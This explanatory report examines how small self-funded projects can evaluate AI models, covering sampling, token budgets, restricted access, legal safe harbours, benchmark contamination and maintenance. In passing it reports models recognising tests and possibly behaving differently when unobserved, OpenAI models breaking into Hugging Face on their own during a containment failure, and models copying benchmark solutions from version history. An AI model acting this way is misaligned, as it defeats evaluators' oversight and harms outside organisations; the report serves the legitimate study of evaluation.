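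AI4Math's headline interval for Grok-4, 74.9% to 83.8%, is too narrow. Its width would be right for 315 different problems, but there were only 105, each run three times. The main comparison between models is sounder because it used a regression that allows for differences between problems. That regression found no significant difference between Grok-4 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

The two studies are compatible, because a second run can establish which model does better on these 105 problems without establishing which would do better on a different 105.

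How many repeats are worth buying depends on the cost of a new problem. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number for a fixed budget:

repeats = √[(variance between runs ÷ variance between problems) × (cost of a problem ÷ cost of a run)]

The first ratio was about 0.28 on Zhou and colleagues' benchmark. If a problem costs $17 and running it once on eight models costs 51 cents, the best number of repeats is about three. If good problems are free, it is better to use more problems and run each one once. Zhou and colleagues still recommend a pilot with two or three runs, because a single run can't show how much the answers vary.

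The AI4Math team warns that the default of two runs may not suit other tasks. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) tests mathematics in several languages, using varied versions of each question. Four of its top ten models still changed rank when the number of versions rose from three to five. This does not contradict AI4Math, because changing a question introduces more variation than repeating it, but it shows how much a ranking can depend on the exact questions.

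Safety test results vary more between runs, because a model may refuse a dangerous request most of the time and occasionally comply. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) collected 20 responses per prompt from a small Llama model. The verdict on one response agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three responses agreed 95% of the time. High agreement can hide failures, because a prompt that draws 9 harmful responses out of 20 still has a safe majority. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) tracked the failure rate itself with up to 100 samples. Its estimates started near zero and levelled off only after a moderate number of samples, so two runs would have missed many of the failures.

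### Getting more from each run

The simplest way to learn more from a small number of runs is to give every model the same items and compare the results item by item. Suppose model A passes 70 of 100 items and model B passes 62. Treated as two separate samples, these scores are compatible with anything from a 5-point lead for B to a 21-point lead for A. But if A alone passed 10 items, B alone passed 2, and they agreed on the rest, the evidence that A is better is stronger. Two equally good models would split 12 disagreements at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. If they had disagreed on 40 items, 24 to 16, the figure would be about 27%. Comparing item by item therefore helps most when the models usually succeed and fail on the same items, and it adds nothing to the API bill. The original AI4Math study used a test of this kind.

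Evaluators can also run fewer items if they choose them well. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) selects 100 questions that can stand in for the 14,000 in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The method draws on item response theory, which uses earlier results to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. According to Hugging Face, the estimated score has an error of about 2%.

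*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes Flash-HELM, which lowers the cost of ranking models by giving every model a cheap, rough test and spending more only on the best ones. It is a shorter version of HELM, a Stanford test suite that covers 42 kinds of task and cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models. Hugging Face reports that cutting the computation by a factor of 100 to 200 left the ranking almost unchanged.

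Agentic tests are much harder to shorten. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solves a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when half the agents succeed, 0.21 when 30% or 70% do, and only 0.02 when 2% do. A task that every agent fails costs a lot to run and doesn't show which agents are better.

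The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in seven benchmarks, and the median savings on the six with cost data totaled about $447 per agent. Rankings from the shortened tests had an average correlation of 0.94 with the full rankings and a worst case of 0.87, while random selections of the same size sometimes fell to 0.54. Hugging Face puts the saving at a factor of 2 to 3.5, compared with 100 to 200 for fixed question sets. Agentic benchmarks save less because they start with dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and every remaining task still needs a long and variable run. A new scaffold can also change which tasks are hard.

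These methods work best for people who use an established benchmark, because somebody has to run the full version first. The filter needs complete results from about five to ten agents to start, and closer to 15 for stable rankings. It failed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, where only four of the 65 tasks were of medium difficulty. A sudden jump in agents' ability can also make the chosen tasks too easy. A solo builder with a new test has no earlier results, but can help later users by publishing the result for every item as well as the total.

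### Why rankings are easier than rare failures

A shortened test can get every score wrong and still rank the models correctly. If the chosen items are harder than the full set, all the scores fall, but the better model usually still scores higher. When *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* tested its selection methods on agents it hadn't used to choose the items, the best methods ranked them well in every kind of trial (correlations of 0.90 to 0.96). Their predictions of the actual scores were much less stable, explaining 90% of the variation in the easiest trial and 54% in the hardest. AI4Math and the programming study both found that models with similar performance are still difficult to rank, but many users only need to know which models are clearly better.

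A small number of runs can miss a rare failure entirely. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 independent runs, and results from earlier models will help only if those models failed on the same kinds of prompt. The filter for middling difficulty would make this worse, because it discards items that nearly every model passes, even when the rare failure is what a safety evaluator is looking for.

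## Which questions a small project cannot answer

A small project cannot answer some questions, no matter how many runs it buys. These questions require access that developers give to few outsiders, much longer attempts at each task, or specialists, secure facilities and legal protection.

### Access to the model

Self-funded projects have to wait for a model's release, and established evaluators often get access only shortly before it. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. These testers often share one API endpoint, the address their software sends requests to, and its rate limit caps how much they can send in a given time. They soon reach that limit and cannot finish large or thorough tests before the release.

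SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to test the Astra model before its public release. NPR reported that SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that such problems arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. A self-funded tester has no early access to lose and no release date to meet. Ordinary accounts also have rate limits, but after the release these only make testing slower.

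Testing a model after its release may be too late to catch some failures. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model whose aims differ from its developer's would already cause harm during training or internal testing. If he is right, the most important tests involve models that customers cannot access, and a small project has no substitute for those tests.

Customers also get the model only with its safeguards on. If it refuses to explain a dangerous procedure, the tester learns that the protections worked on that request, but not whether the model could explain the procedure without them, which matters if somebody later gets around them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter caught the question, the model itself refused, or the interface cut off the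 answer. A test of refusals therefore measures how the whole product behaves and provides little information about the underlying model.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a much higher standard of access. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the Code should give qualified outside evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also see its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and its activations (the numbers it computes internally). But companies can decline to sign and show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories may also go without outside evaluators if they cannot find any after reasonable efforts. A person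 working alone would probably not qualify, since the Code calls for evaluators to follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

Without the model's reasoning and internal data, a tester can see what the model did but has little evidence of why. This has become a bigger problem as models have got better at recognising tests. In a statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching. A clean result could mean that the model behaves well or that it noticed the test. A small project can give the model the same task in an obviously artificial form and in a realistic one. A difference in behaviour would suggest that the model responds to how realistic the task looks, but if there is no difference, the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

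An open-weight model is the best substitute for inside access. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers liked Meta's Llama models partly because they could attack the models on their own machines without losing an account. Anyone with the weights can also read the activations or train the safeguards away. But the findings apply to that model, and a closed model from another company may behave quite differently.

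Chatbot conversations are private, unlike many social media posts, so an outside project cannot see how people use a developer's product or count how often a failure happens to real users. Spiral-Bench can show that a model feeds a delusion in a simulated conversation, but not how many people have had such a conversation. Testing the chat interface as well as the API is closer to ordinary use, but it still does not measure how often real users encounter the failure.

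### Effort per attempt

A model that fails a hard task may simply have run out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training.

The main experiment, led by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models on five benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI released the models between May 2025 and March 2026. Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the history grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run. It received feedback on whether each answer was right in half the runs, and only an acknowledgement in the rest. Every model made five attempts at each task under both conditions.

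The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token limit to the extended one. Where published limits varied, the comparison starts from the highest.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Extended limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
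| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later gave a different one. Scoring only the first or the last answer lowered the success rates on most benchmarks. Counting any correct answer suits questions about misuse, where an attacker can often check whether an answer works, but it overstates what an ordinary user would get.

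A low token cap can also hide progress between generations of models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues also reused data from 71 hacking exercises, on which all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. A project that stopped each run at 100,000 tokens could report that a new model was no better than an old one, even though the new model would have done better with more tokens.

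Raising the cap is expensive. In the earlier 40-step example, a run used 1.24 million tokens and cost $5.60 without caching. At that rate, a run of 10 million tokens would cost about $45, and one attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost about $4,500 per model. In the institute's longest hacking test, a simulated attack on a company network, a run could use 100 million tokens, which would cost about $450 at the same rate.

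Professional evaluators often don't report the limits they set on test runs. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources, including benchmark papers, developers' own reports and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 57 gave no cost cap and 34 did not say how many times a model attempted each task. Readers of those sources cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model or the limits it was tested under, a problem that a small project can avoid at no cost by stating its limits.

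It can also show how much the limit mattered by reporting the success rate at every lower token budget, as Arnal and colleagues did for spending. This takes no extra runs if the harness records when the model first succeeded. McFadyen and colleagues then calculate how fast that rate was still rising at the cap:

growth at the cap = (success rate at the cap − success rate at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2

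Dividing the gain from the last doubling of tokens by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3, gives the gain per tenfold increase. Suppose a model solved 40% of the tasks at half the token cap and 43% at the full cap. Its score is growing by about 10 points per tenfold increase, far above the one-point threshold below which McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak. The result is best reported as "at least 43% at this budget". With only 30 tasks, however, a three-point rise is a single task, so a small project can't measure the growth precisely. Even a flat curve does not prove that the model has reached its limit, because a better scaffold might raise the score.

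Scores also depend on how an evaluator divides the tokens between attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the largest budget into ten short attempts rather than using it on one long attempt raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%, with a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. On FrontierMath, the same change added less than three percentage points, and splitting beat a single long attempt only when the budget was close to 10 million tokens. A small project should therefore use several short attempts for tests of single questions, but one long attempt for most agentic tests.

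These methods make a low score more informative, but it is still not evidence that a dangerous ability is absent. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's Code expects developers who measure such abilities to use state-of-the-art methods for drawing out what a model can do, and to match the resources of the people who might misuse it. Examples include more computation, better tools and scaffolds, and fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. A hostile government can afford all of these, so a model's failure under a $10 cap is very weak evidence of what it could do for such an attacker.

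### People and facilities

Evaluators can claim that a model beats people at a task only if people have done the same task under similar conditions. Collecting this human baseline means paying people for their time. If a test has 30 tasks that each take a skilled person four hours, and three people do each one, the baseline takes 360 hours, or $18,000 at $50 an hour. A small project can instead compare models with one another or reuse a benchmark with published human results. WeirdML relies on estimates of how long people would take.

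Specialist subjects need experts to write the questions and decide what counts as a good answer. A small project can borrow their work. Physicians wrote the scoring criteria for HealthBench, and McFadyen and colleagues had a small, cheap judge model apply them. But the judge can only apply those criteria, so if a new model makes a dangerous mistake that the physicians did not foresee, a project without medical knowledge will probably miss it.

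Computer-based tests cannot answer some questions. A high score on a written test about viruses does not show whether a model would help an untrained person carry out the work in a laboratory. To find out, evaluators would need a suitable laboratory, qualified supervisors, and a trial in which some participants use the model and others do not. A self-funded project can only report how well the model answers written questions, which may be a poor guide to whether people succeed in the laboratory.

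A small project may also be unable to afford the materials for a test. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request to build a harder security benchmark in which models find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Flaws that developers have already fixed cost nothing to use, but a model's training data may include descriptions of them.

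Agentic security tests also need containment, meaning barriers that keep the model inside the test. The evaluator gives the model tools, a network and a target to attack. If the network is accidentally connected to the internet, or an invented target has the same address as a real one, the model may attack a real organisation while following its instructions. Good containment requires a closed network, passwords that work only on that network, a record of every action and somebody who can stop the run.

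Large AI companies have struggled to contain their own evaluations. In 2026, some of these evaluations reached real organisations, and in one case OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during a safety test. If OpenAI's staff could not contain that test, a person who leaves a harness running overnight on a home computer probably could not either. Chan told Axios that tighter barriers help but are hard to secure against something much smarter than the people who build them.

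A safer design for a small project uses simulated tools that return prepared text and cannot act on anything real. This design can show whether a model chooses to attack when it has the opportunity, but not whether the attack would succeed against a defended network.

### Terms of service and the law

Testing safeguards usually means asking a model for things the developer's rules forbid. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers in early 2024 and found that the terms of service generally discouraged such work, and often let the company close an account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Repeated suspensions without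 refunds can cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

For a project with one account per vendor, a single suspension removes that vendor's models from every later comparison. But a tester who obeys the vendor's rules cannot find out whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker who ignores those rules. Longpre and colleagues also describe researchers who chose less sensitive topics because they feared the consequences. These accounts come from informal discussions among people who did safety research, so they cannot show how common the problem was or how many others never started such work.

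Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. US law otherwise lets companies sue over unauthorised access to a computer or over getting around technical protections on copyrighted work. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would reinstate any it suspended wrongly. In return, researchers would test only permitted systems, respect users' privacy, report their findings promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

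Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers who pose as researchers could still be punished, because the legal protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. This argument is weaker for account suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly whether to block suspicious requests. They therefore suggest that universities and nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or that companies offer a transparent appeals process. Advance approval would help academics more than self-funded testers without an institution, who would depend mostly on appeals. A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal law, which in some places forbids generating certain images even for a test.

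Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by several of the same researchers, repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. It relied on the same review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence of whether protections had changed since then.

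HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting flaws to companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. Adoption is voluntary, and the announcement named no company that had signed up. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research.

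The large developers mostly prefer their own programmes, which reward reports of selected problems. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. A hijack must work at least half the time to qualify, so a 1-in-100 failure would not count, however serious it was. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A separate OpenAI programme accepts some biology-related jailbreaks, but only from approved applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is awkward for a project whose main product is a public record.

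Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Until May 2026, Anthropic's vulnerability policy (2026) excluded adversarial testing of its models, directed reports of jailbreaks to a separate address and left the company to decide who was acting in good faith. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now invites people to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, in its more heavily protected models. These programmes allow independent testers to attack some safeguards, but do not give them general permission to attack a model and publish the results.

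### Claims a small project can and cannot support

A small project's most reliable findings are about what a model did during testing. If the model didn't show a behavior, the reason may be a refusal, a low budget, a weak scaffold or the model's awareness of the test.

| Claim | Can a small outside project support it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model can fail in this way | Yes | One failure that others can reproduce is enough |
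| The model can do this task | Yes | One verified success on a new task is enough, if the project states the budget and settings |
| One version fails more often than another | Yes, under stated conditions | Both versions must get the same items, settings and budget, and the difference must be larger than chance would explain |
| The failure rate is below 1% | Only for similar prompts and settings | By the rule of three, this takes about 300 clean, independent runs |
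| The model does better than experts | Only with a human baseline | Experts must do the same tasks under similar conditions |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | No | Safeguards may hide it, and a better-funded attacker may draw it out |
| The safeguards will stop a determined attacker | No | The project can try only some attacks, and the rules forbid many of them |
| The failure affects a certain share of users | No | Only the developer can see how people use the product |
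| The model would help an untrained person to make a weapon | No | This takes a supervised trial with people, not only a written test |
| The model is safe | No | This would require evidence about every important use, attack and rare failure |

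## Why an evaluation decays without upkeep

Even a sound result applies only to the test items, model versions, software and graders that produced it. All of these can change or fail after publication while the leaderboard page looks the same.

| What goes wrong | What the reader of an old leaderboard sees |
|---|---|
| Contamination: items or answers enter the training data of later models | Newer models score higher, and nothing shows how much of the gain is memory |
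| Saturation: the best models reach the top of the scale | Several models within a point or two of each other, in an order that is mostly chance |
| A vendor retires a model version | A score that nobody can check by running the test again |
| An API or a piece of software changes | An ordinary-looking score that a new run fails to match |
| The judge model changes | Old and new models side by side, graded by different standards |
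| Somebody finds a grader error late | Right answers counted as wrong, or wrong ones as right, until somebody corrects the page |

### Two well-funded benchmarks

Money does not prevent decay, as two programming benchmarks showed in 2026. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a bug report and the unrepaired code, and its fix must pass tests it cannot see. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each. In August 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers began quoting their scores on it whenever they launched a model.

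Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found that 59.4% had tests or descriptions so faulty that even an excellent programmer could fail. One test required a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentions. Another checked for fixes to three bugs when the description covered one.

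The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest score a model could fairly earn would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record of 80.9%. A reader who saw that record would have thought the best model still couldn't do about a fifth of the tasks, but faults in the test may have caused most of those failures.

The audit also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the release notes of the software it was repairing. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID, and it included the line numbers of the change.

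This proves that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much their scores rose as a result. The increase could be large. A model that can solve 60% of the problems unaided, and has memorised the answers to a random 20% of the whole set, will score 68%.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had introduced the previous September as "contamination-resistant". Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate review by five engineers per task counted 249.

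The errors in this benchmark also raised scores. The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 passes, but even by the lower count of broken tasks only 531 were sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

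OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests that its models fail, but its evidence of contamination also casts doubt on its own models' scores. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the older benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

The two audits took at least 828 and 1,430 expert reviews, far more than a self-funded project could buy. A small project can have an AI model look for bad items, as OpenAI did, but should not rely on it to find lenient tests. OpenAI's agents judged that 4.1% of the benchmark had tests that were too lenient, while the engineers put the figure at 9.4%.

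Scores on both benchmarks stayed well below 100%, where saturation is usually easiest to see. Systems can score 100% on a safety test that misses the most important differences between them. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues contrast systems that are 99.9% and 99.999% reliable, which fail once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 uses. Both would usually get a perfect score on a 300-item test.

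### Models that change and software that breaks

When a vendor withdraws a model, the project can no longer rerun its evaluations of that model. If somebody later suspects a bug in the harness, the only evidence left is the evaluation log, provided the project kept it.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Version Drift* describes a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found substantial differences on tasks such as mathematics and programming. A leaderboard row labelled "GPT-4" could refer to either version. Some vendors now offer model names that include a date, and a project that records the full name at least lets readers know which version it tested.

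Software updates cause similar problems. Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that managed Inspect Evals in 2025, reported that evaluations had stopped working entirely when Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of its software. It warned that such updates can also change how an evaluation behaves without anyone noticing. These unnoticed changes are more harmful than a crash, because the evaluation still produces results that people may wrongly trust.

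New models can also break an old harness. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) for its harness, Inspect, lists a fix dated 31 October 2026 for an error that affected Claude models the software did not recognise. A project that has not updated its harness for a year may hit many such errors. If the project counts failed calls as wrong answers, the new model will look worse than it is.

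Sometimes part of the test becomes unusable. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified problems that it has validated on its own systems. A score of 80% on those could correspond to between 77.4% and 80.6% on the full set. Epoch also made major improvements to its scaffold in February 2026, so a model tested in March had an advantage over one tested in January.

The judge is often a commercial model too, and its vendor can change or retire it. A project that saved every answer can have a new judge grade all of them again, including answers from models that no longer exist. SpeechMap needed saved answers to compare its old and new judges. Without saved answers, a project can only mix two grading standards or start again.

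### The reliability panels as a method

The operator of the reliability panels designed the procedure mainly to prevent contamination. According to the appeal on Manifund, the operator first writes new items for eight kinds of failure, such as trusting a list-style web article over an official filing, or giving way when a user wrongly objects. The operator publishes a hash of each item before making the first API call. A fixed rule grades every answer. The operator reads every recorded failure, and a judge model from another vendor decides the records marked "abstain", apparently the ones the rule could not settle. The operator then publishes the items, answers and labels, and starts the next panel with new items. The operator has used this procedure for one full panel of 1,190 records and for the test of Kimi K3.

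The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a different one. There is no practical way to recover the text from its hash. Suppose an evaluator publishes the hash of an item on Monday, tests the models on Tuesday and publishes the item on Friday. Anyone can hash Friday's text and compare it with Monday's hash. A match proves that the evaluator had this exact text on Monday and did not reword it after seeing Tuesday's answers. Until Friday, the published hash also gives AI developers no text to train on. Very short items need some random text added before hashing, because an outsider could otherwise guess the wording and confirm the guess.

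The match does not prove that testing began on Tuesday. The evaluator could have tried a hundred items on Sunday, kept the 50 with the most striking results and hashed only those. The earlier calls would appear in the vendors' records, but readers cannot see those records. An evaluator could also publish 100 hashes and later reveal only 50 items, so readers should check that every hash has a matching item. A hash of the question does not cover the answers, so the evaluator could ask each question five times and publish the worst response. A valid hash also does not show that an item is well written.

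Monday's date needs separate proof. The operator stores the hashes in git, a program that records every change to a set of files, but git normally takes dates from the user's own computer, and users can rewrite the history. The operator therefore also enters the hashes in what the appeal calls a tamper-evident witness chain. In a typical chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks all the later ones. But somebody who holds the only copy can rebuild the whole chain, so it is convincing only if other people have copies or an outside service records the dates.

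Hashes cannot reveal a bad grader either. Two graders in this panel passed their own test cases but misjudged real output. This happens easily because the same person usually writes both the rule and its test cases, with the same idea of what an answer will look like. For example, a rule that searches for "I ran the tests" will miss a false claim that "all tests pass". The operator found the errors by reading the output and published the corrected labels next to the graders' verdicts.

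Someone who read only the failures would miss any bad answers that the grader passed. The appeal also mentions a blind check but does not explain whether it covers passes.

The appeal contains little about how the five models performed. It reports a null result for one of the eight failure modes and a deduction from the top score for possible contamination. Every cell has a Wilson interval, and the notes explain which differences are larger than the noise. Since correcting the two mismatched rows, the operator has added an automatic test of every published row.

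Two further studies have a design but no results. One would test whether a model still behaves correctly in a new conversation after a user has corrected it. The other would give a model the same task twice, with one politically or morally loaded word changed, and check whether it does less complete work.

All of this is the operator's own account, written to raise money. Web searches did not turn up the GitHub repository it names, so the hashes, records and corrections remain unverified.

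### Publishing items or keeping them private

Publishing a test's items lets outsiders rerun it and find its faults, but also makes the items available as training data. OpenAI recommends putting published items behind a password and adding canary strings, unique pieces of text that help developers find a test and remove it from their training data. The strings work only if developers do this filtering.

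Keeping the items private protects them better, but readers must then trust the evaluator, and errors can stay hidden longer. The vendor also receives the items whenever somebody tests its model through the API. Abbas and colleagues found private test sets hard to include in Inspect Evals because each owner restricts access differently, and they call for one trusted system that everyone could use.

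The reliability panels rotate their test items, keeping them private until the test and publishing them afterwards. Readers can then check the old items, while models are tested on new ones. Someone has to write new items for every panel, which is partly why most of the money the operator requests would pay for working time rather than API use.

Rotating the test items makes panels hard to compare. If a model fails 10% of July's items and 20% of August's, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model got worse or the new items were harder, even with thousands of runs. The operator plans to track changes in the models through monthly panels, but the appeal does not explain how to separate the two causes.

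One solution is to run the same reference model on every panel. If its failure rate also doubles in August, the items are probably harder. But the reference model's results also have sampling error, which increases the margin of error for a change between panels from about 18 percentage points to about 26, with 30 runs per cell and failure rates around 15%. The reference model must also stay available, so an open-weight model is the safest choice. Another solution is to keep a few secret items in every panel, although the vendors would then receive those items repeatedly.

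### What it takes to maintain a shared collection

Inspect Evals shares this work among many people. Abbas and colleagues describe a system in which volunteers, in groups of five to ten engineers under one manager, spent five weeks rewriting published evaluations for the collection. They wrote a plan for the manager and a colleague to review, and later tested each other's code in pairs. Contributors also had to read the logs, because a broken tool can make a capable model look incompetent and a model can sometimes get points by exploiting the scoring.

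They then ran frontier models on part of the data and tried to match the published scores to within 5%. Results fell outside that range fairly often, and each miss needed an investigation. Abbas and colleagues blame papers that leave out settings such as the temperature. Chance probably explains some of the misses too. If a model's true score is 50% and the check uses 100 questions, even a perfect copy of the evaluation will be off by more than five percentage points about a quarter of the time. People also had to repeat the manual tests whenever the code changed.

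Version numbers help users see which results they can compare. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives each task a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change might affect scores, and the letter advances when a change affects only how users start the task. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* lists two changes to MLE-bench a week apart. The task moved to 3-A on 19 February 2026, when the maintainers removed a competition about whales that was no longer available, and then to 4-B, after changes that included a new time limit.

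Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests rerunning older models on the new version to compare models across such a change. One pass through MLE-bench costs roughly $5,500, so rerunning five models would cost about $27,500. Models that the vendor has retired can't be rerun.

By autumn 2025 the collection had more than 90 evaluations and too few staff. Arcadia Impact had asked for enough money to double its team from 1.5 full-time staff to three, but received enough for 1.2. It calculated that its engineers needed at least 68 hours to answer most bug reports and code submissions on time, usually within three days, and expected them to have fewer than 45. Users told Arcadia Impact that they ran their own checks because they did not trust some of the evaluations, so several organisations were repeating the same work. These figures come from a funding request, so Arcadia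 Impact had a reason to stress the shortage, but it also admitted faults in its own product.

In 2026 the maintainers stopped trying to keep every evaluation in one package. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that different evaluations needed conflicting versions of the same software, and that thorough checks made adding new evaluations too slow. Since 8 May, authors have kept new evaluations in their own repositories and submitted a short file listing where to find them. An update to one of these evaluations can no longer break another. Automated checks, some run by Claude, screen for security problems and test whether the description is accurate.

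Someone with a new evaluation can now list it with Inspect Evals without handing over the code, but has to repair it alone. The project's *Technical Contribution Guide* still says that it generally does not accept evaluations designed by individuals unless others have published or adopted them, or there is strong evidence that they are credible and useful.

Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the collection. It accepts code changes only from pre-approved contributors and asks everyone else to report problems and upload their logs. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) is dated 23 November, 59 days after the Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), a rate of about one new version a week. Even with such frequent updates, one evaluation, a test of scientific knowledge, does not run on Python 3.13 or 3.14 because the package does not install a required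 library on those versions.

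## When everything depends on one person

Inspect Evals can lose a volunteer and keep going, because other people know the code and have permission to change it. Software engineers measure this resilience with the truck factor, named for the question of how many people a truck would have to hit before a project was in serious trouble. It is the smallest number of contributors whose departure would leave nobody able to maintain the project, so a project run by one person has a truck factor of one.

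### Estimating the truck factor

In larger projects the answer is less obvious, so researchers estimate it from the change history, which records who edited each file and when. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, begin by giving each developer a score for each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × created + 0.164 × own changes − 0.321 × ln(1 + other people's changes)

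"Created" is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file. Suppose Ana created a file and changed it ten times, and Ben changed it five times. Ana scores 5.46 and Ben scores 3.34, which is 61% of her score, so only Ana counts. If Ben had also made ten changes, he would have 79% of her score and would count too.

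The method then removes the person with the most files, and repeats this until fewer than half of the project's files still have an author. The number of people removed is the truck factor. If Ana is the only author of six files out of ten, removing her leaves four files with an author, so the truck factor is one.

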